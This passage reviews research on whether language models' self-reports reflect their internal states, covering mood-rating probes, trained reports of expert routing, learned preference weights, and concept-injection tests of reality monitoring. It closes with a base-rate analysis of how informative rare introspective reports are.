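Some studies ask models to rate their confidence or mood as a number, and Anthropic uses such ratings in its assessments of model welfare. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, compared ratings with internal measurements in eight open models of 1 to 27 billion parameters. They generated 100 ten-turn conversations with each model and examined four states they call wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity.

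For each state, Martorell and Bianchi built a linear probe from the difference between a model's activations when it was told to act, say, happy and when it was told to act sad. After every turn, they asked the model to rate itself from 0 to 9, then removed the question and the rating so that neither could affect later turns. Earlier comparisons had measured the internal state only after the question. Martorell and Bianchi also measured it during the reply before the question, which is the state the rating is meant to describe.

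The ratings were only weakly related to that earlier state. For three of the four states, the average rating rose over the conversation while the probe score fell. Where ratings and probe scores had a significant positive relationship, the probe score before the question explained an average of 2.0% of the variation in the ratings, compared with 13.6% for the score at the start of the answer.

The rating question changed the model's internal state. Martorell and Bianchi compared the probe score after that question with the score at the same point after the user's real next message. The scores typically differed by 3.1 standard deviations, a very large shift. A question about the length of the last reply caused an equally large shift, so the effect didn't depend on asking about feelings.

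The ratings still depended partly on the models' internal states. When the researchers pushed the activations along a probe's direction, the rating changed as expected in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state. But the rating was most strongly linked to the probe for its own state in only 9 of the 32, so a "happiness" rating could reflect interest more than happiness. The models' ratings of themselves also rose and fell with their ratings of the user, and larger models' ratings did not match the right state any better.

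These probes may measure the mood a model expresses in its text rather than a separate inner state. The model also generates its rating from the token at the start of the answer, so a probe there could partly detect the coming rating. Neither problem makes the ratings more reliable, since they failed to track even the mood of the model's previous reply. But the researchers used compressed versions of fairly small models and didn't let them reason first, so the results may not hold for leading models.

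### Training models on facts about their own networks

Many facts about a model's internal state have exact answers, unlike moods, which are hard to measure. Geiping trained models to report which expert the router had chosen for a word, how uncertain they had been about the next token, and which token they had ranked third most likely. He compares this ability to proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are, and distinguishes it from introspection because an outsider with access to the network can check every answer.

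A model could learn to answer these questions without using its internal state, for example by memorising which expert usually handles the word "cat". Geiping therefore gave less weight to training examples that a simple table of words and their usual answers could solve. Training also changes the router's choices, so he took each correct answer from the same forward pass he used for training. When the choice for a word had changed by the end of training, the model mostly reported the current choice, which is good evidence of grounding.

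A harder test used cases in which two experts were almost tied. Tiny rounding differences can then decide which one the router chooses, depending on whether the computer processes a text alone or together with others. The text is the same both times, so a model can identify the chosen expert only from its internal state. The models named one of the two tied experts, but they picked the right one no more often than chance. They may have been reconstructing the router's choice from related information instead of reading it directly. The models also could not learn to answer some questions, such as how much of the routing weight went to the leading expert.

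Atkinson and colleagues studied self-reports that a model had not been directly trained to give. They trained Qwen3 32B to make choices for 100 fictional characters. One of them, Gregor Samsa, might choose between washing machines according to weights for noise, price and three other attributes. The model learned only from examples of choices and never saw the weights. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked it how heavily it had weighted each attribute.

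After 1,000 training steps, the model's choices matched the hidden weights well, with a correlation of 0.82, but the weights it reported had a correlation of only 0.25 with the weights that guided its choices. After 3,000 steps, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, even though the model had not been trained on reports. It couldn't have inferred the weights by rereading its choices, because it had made them in other conversations. Because the weights were random, it also couldn't have guessed them accurately from common sense, such as by assuming that people prefer quiet machines.

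The researchers then looked inside the network for evidence that the model's reports draw on the preferences that determine its choices. If they do, reporting and choosing should use many of the same weights. The researchers trained small sets of extra weights, each for one new character, on top of both versions of the model. For each set, they estimated which weights mattered for choosing and which for reporting. The similarity between the two estimates averaged 0.34 for the later version, whose reports were accurate, and 0.08 for the earlier one, whose reports were not.

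In principle, this method could assess a report without anyone reading it. It can't yet be used to judge a single model, because the two groups' scores overlapped. All 32 accurate reporters were also built on the later version and all 32 inaccurate ones on the earlier version, so the difference may partly reflect other changes between the versions. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate model with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", one whose reports are right although they come from a different source than its choices.

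### Can a model tell a planted thought from an image?

Lindsey also tested whether models confuse injected concepts with what they read. He injected a concept while the model processed an unrelated sentence, then asked it either to name the word it was thinking about or to repeat the sentence. All the models succeeded at both tasks far more often than chance, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best.

Reality monitoring is psychologists' term for the ability to tell what one has perceived from what one has imagined. *Did I See It or Think It?* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability in six models that accept images. Each model received an image, sometimes with an injected concept, and had to state what it saw, whether a thought had been injected, and what the thought was.

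When given a plain gray image, Gemma 3 27B detected and named the injected concept in 35% of trials without claiming to see it. It gave only three false alarms in 972 trials without an injection. An injection could also make a model name the concept without detecting the injection. To control for this, the researchers asked Gemma for the first word that came to mind, without mentioning injected thoughts. It named the concept only 3% of the time.

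The other models did not show this ability. Qwen3-VL 8B reported an injected thought in 61% of trials but named the right concept in only 3%, less often than when the researchers asked it for the first word that came to mind. It could apparently detect a disturbance but not identify it.

Gemma's success depended on narrow conditions. When the image showed an unrelated object, its rate of correct reports fell from 35% to 3%. Doubling the strength of the injection made Gemma report the concept as visible in the image in 51% of trials, up from 23%. Without a sentence in the prompt stating that injected thoughts are separate from the image, the rate of correct reports fell to 10%. When the question about the injection came before the one about the image, the rate fell to zero.

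In that last case, the concept was still available inside the network. When the researchers added a direction that pushed Gemma towards reporting an injection, it named the right concept 39% of the time. With another prompt, which led Gemma to report the concept as something it saw, adding the same direction produced more claims of an injection but hardly any more correct reports.

Models also mistook ordinary associations for planted thoughts. With a reworded prompt and no injection, Gemma reported an injected thought for 93% of pictures of objects. It named "temptation" for an apple and "loyalty" for a dog. The low rate of false alarms with the main prompt may therefore not hold when someone phrases the question differently.

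Planted concepts also affected ordinary image descriptions. The researchers injected visual patterns for absent objects into the part of the context that held real photographs, then asked for a one-sentence caption in a prompt that didn't mention thoughts. The captions mentioned the absent object 87% of the time, and never without the injection. This shows one way a model could end up describing things that aren't in an image, but not how often it happens naturally. The false descriptions in the Mirage study arose without this kind of intervention.

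### From planted thoughts to ordinary answers

The injection experiments show that what a model writes about its internal states can depend on those states. In some models, a change inside the network can lead to a correct report even when the text offers no clue. This result is important, but it covers only part of what people usually ask about.

Detecting an injected concept such as "bread" doesn't require access to a process like the one a model uses to add 36 and 59. The concept is a single pattern that a researcher adds at a known place, often at a strength chosen because it works, whereas the addition runs through many layers and its parts may have no simple name. Lindsey also warns that the results may not carry over to natural conditions, because models do not encounter injected concepts during ordinary training.

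Even a successful report contains unverified claims. Opus 4.1 described one injected concept as overly intense and standing out unnaturally. The experiment confirmed that the model had detected and identified the concept, but Lindsey thinks the description may be an embellishment that the prompt encouraged.

The prompt also affects the false alarm rate. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it said yes in 20% of trials without an injection and 42% of trials with one. Its answer suggested that it had recognised the concept in only 2 of 50 trials with an injection. This vaguer question is closer to what a curious user would ask, and a "yes" to it is much weaker evidence than a "yes" in the main experiment.

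The problem is worse when the states are rare. Suppose one conversation in a hundred contained an internal state as unusual as a planted thought, and the model reported it correctly 20% of the time. In 10,000 conversations, it would correctly report 20 of the 100 such states. Zero false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. At that rate, the model would also make 297 false reports in the other 9,900 conversations, and only about 6% of all its reports would be right.

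A denial is also weak evidence that no thought was planted. If a thought is planted in half of all trials, and the model denies 80% of planted thoughts and never reports one that isn't there, a "no" lowers the probability that a thought was planted only from 50% to 44%.

Some everyday self-reports seem to have an internal basis, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku's statement that it had no record of Michael Batkin. But Lindsey notes that the mechanism that recognises a name appears to work separately from the one that retrieves facts about the person. The model can therefore judge that it knows something without checking whether it does.
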